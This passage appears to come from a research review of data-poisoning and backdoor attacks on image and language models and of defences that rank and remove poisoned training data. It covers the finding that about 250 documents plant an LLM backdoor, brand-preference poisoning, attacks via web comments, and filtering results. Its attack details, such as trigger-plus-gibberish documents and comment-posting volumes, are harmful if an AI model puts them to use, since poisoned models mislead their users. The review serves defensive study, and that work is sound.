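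Tests on gradient matching attacks gave the clearest later support for the idea that only some poison is effective. On CIFAR-10, Delta-Influence found just 19% of the poisoned images, but deleting the images it selected ended the attack. When the researchers instead deleted the other 81%, the attack still succeeded every time. On CIFAR-100, deleting the 62% of the poison it found ended the attack, while deleting the other 38% didn't.

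The comparison isn't quite even, though, because the first deletion on CIFAR-10, with a precision of 3.3%, also removed roughly 2,800 clean pictures, while the second removed only poison. Some of those clean pictures may have been helping the attack, for example because they resembled the target. The results also come from only three runs for each dataset.

Delta-Influence needs at least one mistake by the model to trace, so it can't help a defender who has never seen the trigger in use. Starting from a known poisoned training image instead was less reliable. Against gradient matching on CIFAR-10, this approach found only 8% of the poison, and the attack still worked.

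### 250 documents in a language model

Backdoors that need only a fixed number of examples are a particular problem for language models, because their training sets are large. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many poisoned documents an attacker needs to plant a backdoor.

The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. In the main tests, each model trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the largest had over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text to make the model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Each poisoned document contained an ordinary passage, then the trigger phrase, then 400–900 random tokens.

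The attack didn't work with 100 poisoned documents, but it worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, an existing chat model, to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack's success. But in another test, where a trigger made a model switch from English to German, the backdoor slowly weakened when training continued on clean text alone after the attack.

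Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and Anthropic warns that the same pattern may not hold for larger models or for harder goals such as writing insecure code. The study also didn't test whether a backdoor planted at this early stage would survive the safety training that developers normally add later.

Graf and colleagues studied a subtler attack, which makes a model favour one company over its rival. They trained models on data with different shares of poison, which shows roughly what would happen if a defender removed 90% or 99% of it. The table shows how many percentage points more often the model preferred the attacker's chosen company.

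| Model size | 0.1% of tokens poisoned | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters | 18.6 | 9.5 | 3.0 |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 19.0 | 18.7 | 11.2 |

The effect shrinks steadily in the small model as the poison becomes rarer, but in the large model a 90% cut in poison makes almost no difference, and a 99% cut leaves more than half of the effect. Much of this contrast disappears when the poison is counted in tokens. The large model was trained on 20 times as much text, so its training data contained about 520,000 poisoned tokens at a rate of 0.001%. The small model's data contained about 260,000 at 0.01%, and the two effects are close, at 11.2 and 9.5 points.

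Later ordinary fine-tuning on clean conversations lowered the large model's preference more than either cut did, to only 2–3 points above normal at all three poison levels.

### Why ranking matters more than the amount deleted

Suppose an attacker has planted 250 documents and the defender deletes 1% of the training text at random. On average, this removes 2 or 3 poisoned documents and leaves about 247. If 100 documents are too few for the attack to work, as in Souly and colleagues' tests, the defender has to remove at least 150, or 60% of the poison. Doing that by random deletion would mean discarding about 60% of the whole training set. If the defender could instead rank the documents so that 150 of the poisoned ones fell in the top 1%, discarding that 1% would be enough.

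The attacker can raise the required recall by planting more poisoned documents. To leave only 100 of them in the data, the defender must find 80% if there are 500 and 90% if there are 1,000. A high recall may therefore still be too low, and the defender can't tell without knowing how many poisoned documents the attacker planted.

Li and colleagues measured how much ranking helped by having other filters delete as many examples as TraceGuard did. TraceGuard nearly stopped the BadCLIP++ attack, but the attack still succeeded more than 87% of the time after random deletion. The same was true after filtering out examples whose captions didn't match their images, or examples that were atypical of the dataset.

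*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an extreme case of poor ranking, in a test that mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones from a set of mathematics problems. The researchers set several filters to flag 2% of the data, the true share of poison. Most caught none of it, although random selection would have caught about two examples on average. The poisoned examples were fluent, relevant and free of harmful content, so there was little for the filters to detect.

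### Removing poison from summarisation models

In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) used influence scores to narrow the search before checking the content of the examples. They poisoned the data used to fine-tune models that summarise documents. Some poisoned summaries reversed the mood of the original, and others added toxic language, false facts or social bias.

The defence first estimates each training example's influence on 1,000 clean validation documents and keeps the 20% with the largest scores, whether helpful or harmful, for further checking. A second filter compares each of these examples' summaries with its document and flags mismatches, such as a cheerful summary of a gloomy article. Finally, the defence adjusts the trained model to fit the flagged examples worse, which avoids retraining.

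With 10% of the data poisoned, the top 20% by influence contained 71–86% of the poison, depending on the model and attack. Thota and Nilizadeh report a recall of 84–94% after the second filter. That filter receives only the top 20%, so the recall can't be a share of all the poison. If it is a share of the poison that reached the second filter, the defence found roughly 60–80% of the total.

Adjusting the model removed the unwanted behaviour in 85% of cases and barely affected the quality of ordinary summaries. Deleting the poison and retraining removed the behaviour in every case. In that comparison, retraining took 18 minutes and adjusting took 14, so deleting the poison gave a better result for little extra time. Adjusting makes more sense for larger models, where it took about eight minutes and retraining took several hours.

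The researchers also tested an attacker who deliberately included poison with medium and low influence. Recall fell from 90% to 74%, but the share of cases repaired fell only from 90.5% to 89.2%, as one would expect if the missed poison was mostly ineffective. The 89.2% figure is uncertain, because elsewhere the paper gives a lower range of 78–82% for attackers who know the defence. The second filter also checks only for the four kinds of harm its designers anticipated, so a new kind might pass through it.

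### Filtering text before pretraining

Developers of language models already discard most of the web pages they collect, mainly to improve quality. In Graf and colleagues' tests, such filters rejected 94.5% of pages with planted comments and 92.8% of pages with ordinary ones, so they didn't selectively remove the poison.

An attacker can make up for such losses by posting more. Graf and colleagues estimated a 0.13% chance of success for each page, so getting 250 documents into the training data would take about 190,000 attempts. They think automated commenting tools could make that many.

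Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the signal from gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims meant to change a model's beliefs, which are fluent and so look worth keeping.

Graf and colleagues suggest three filters based on where text came from instead of how it reads. Developers could remove comments or filter them separately, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and compare copies of a page from different dates to find newly added comments. These filters could catch fluent poison that a quality filter would keep, but they would also discard many genuine comments, and the researchers haven't yet measured how well the filters work.
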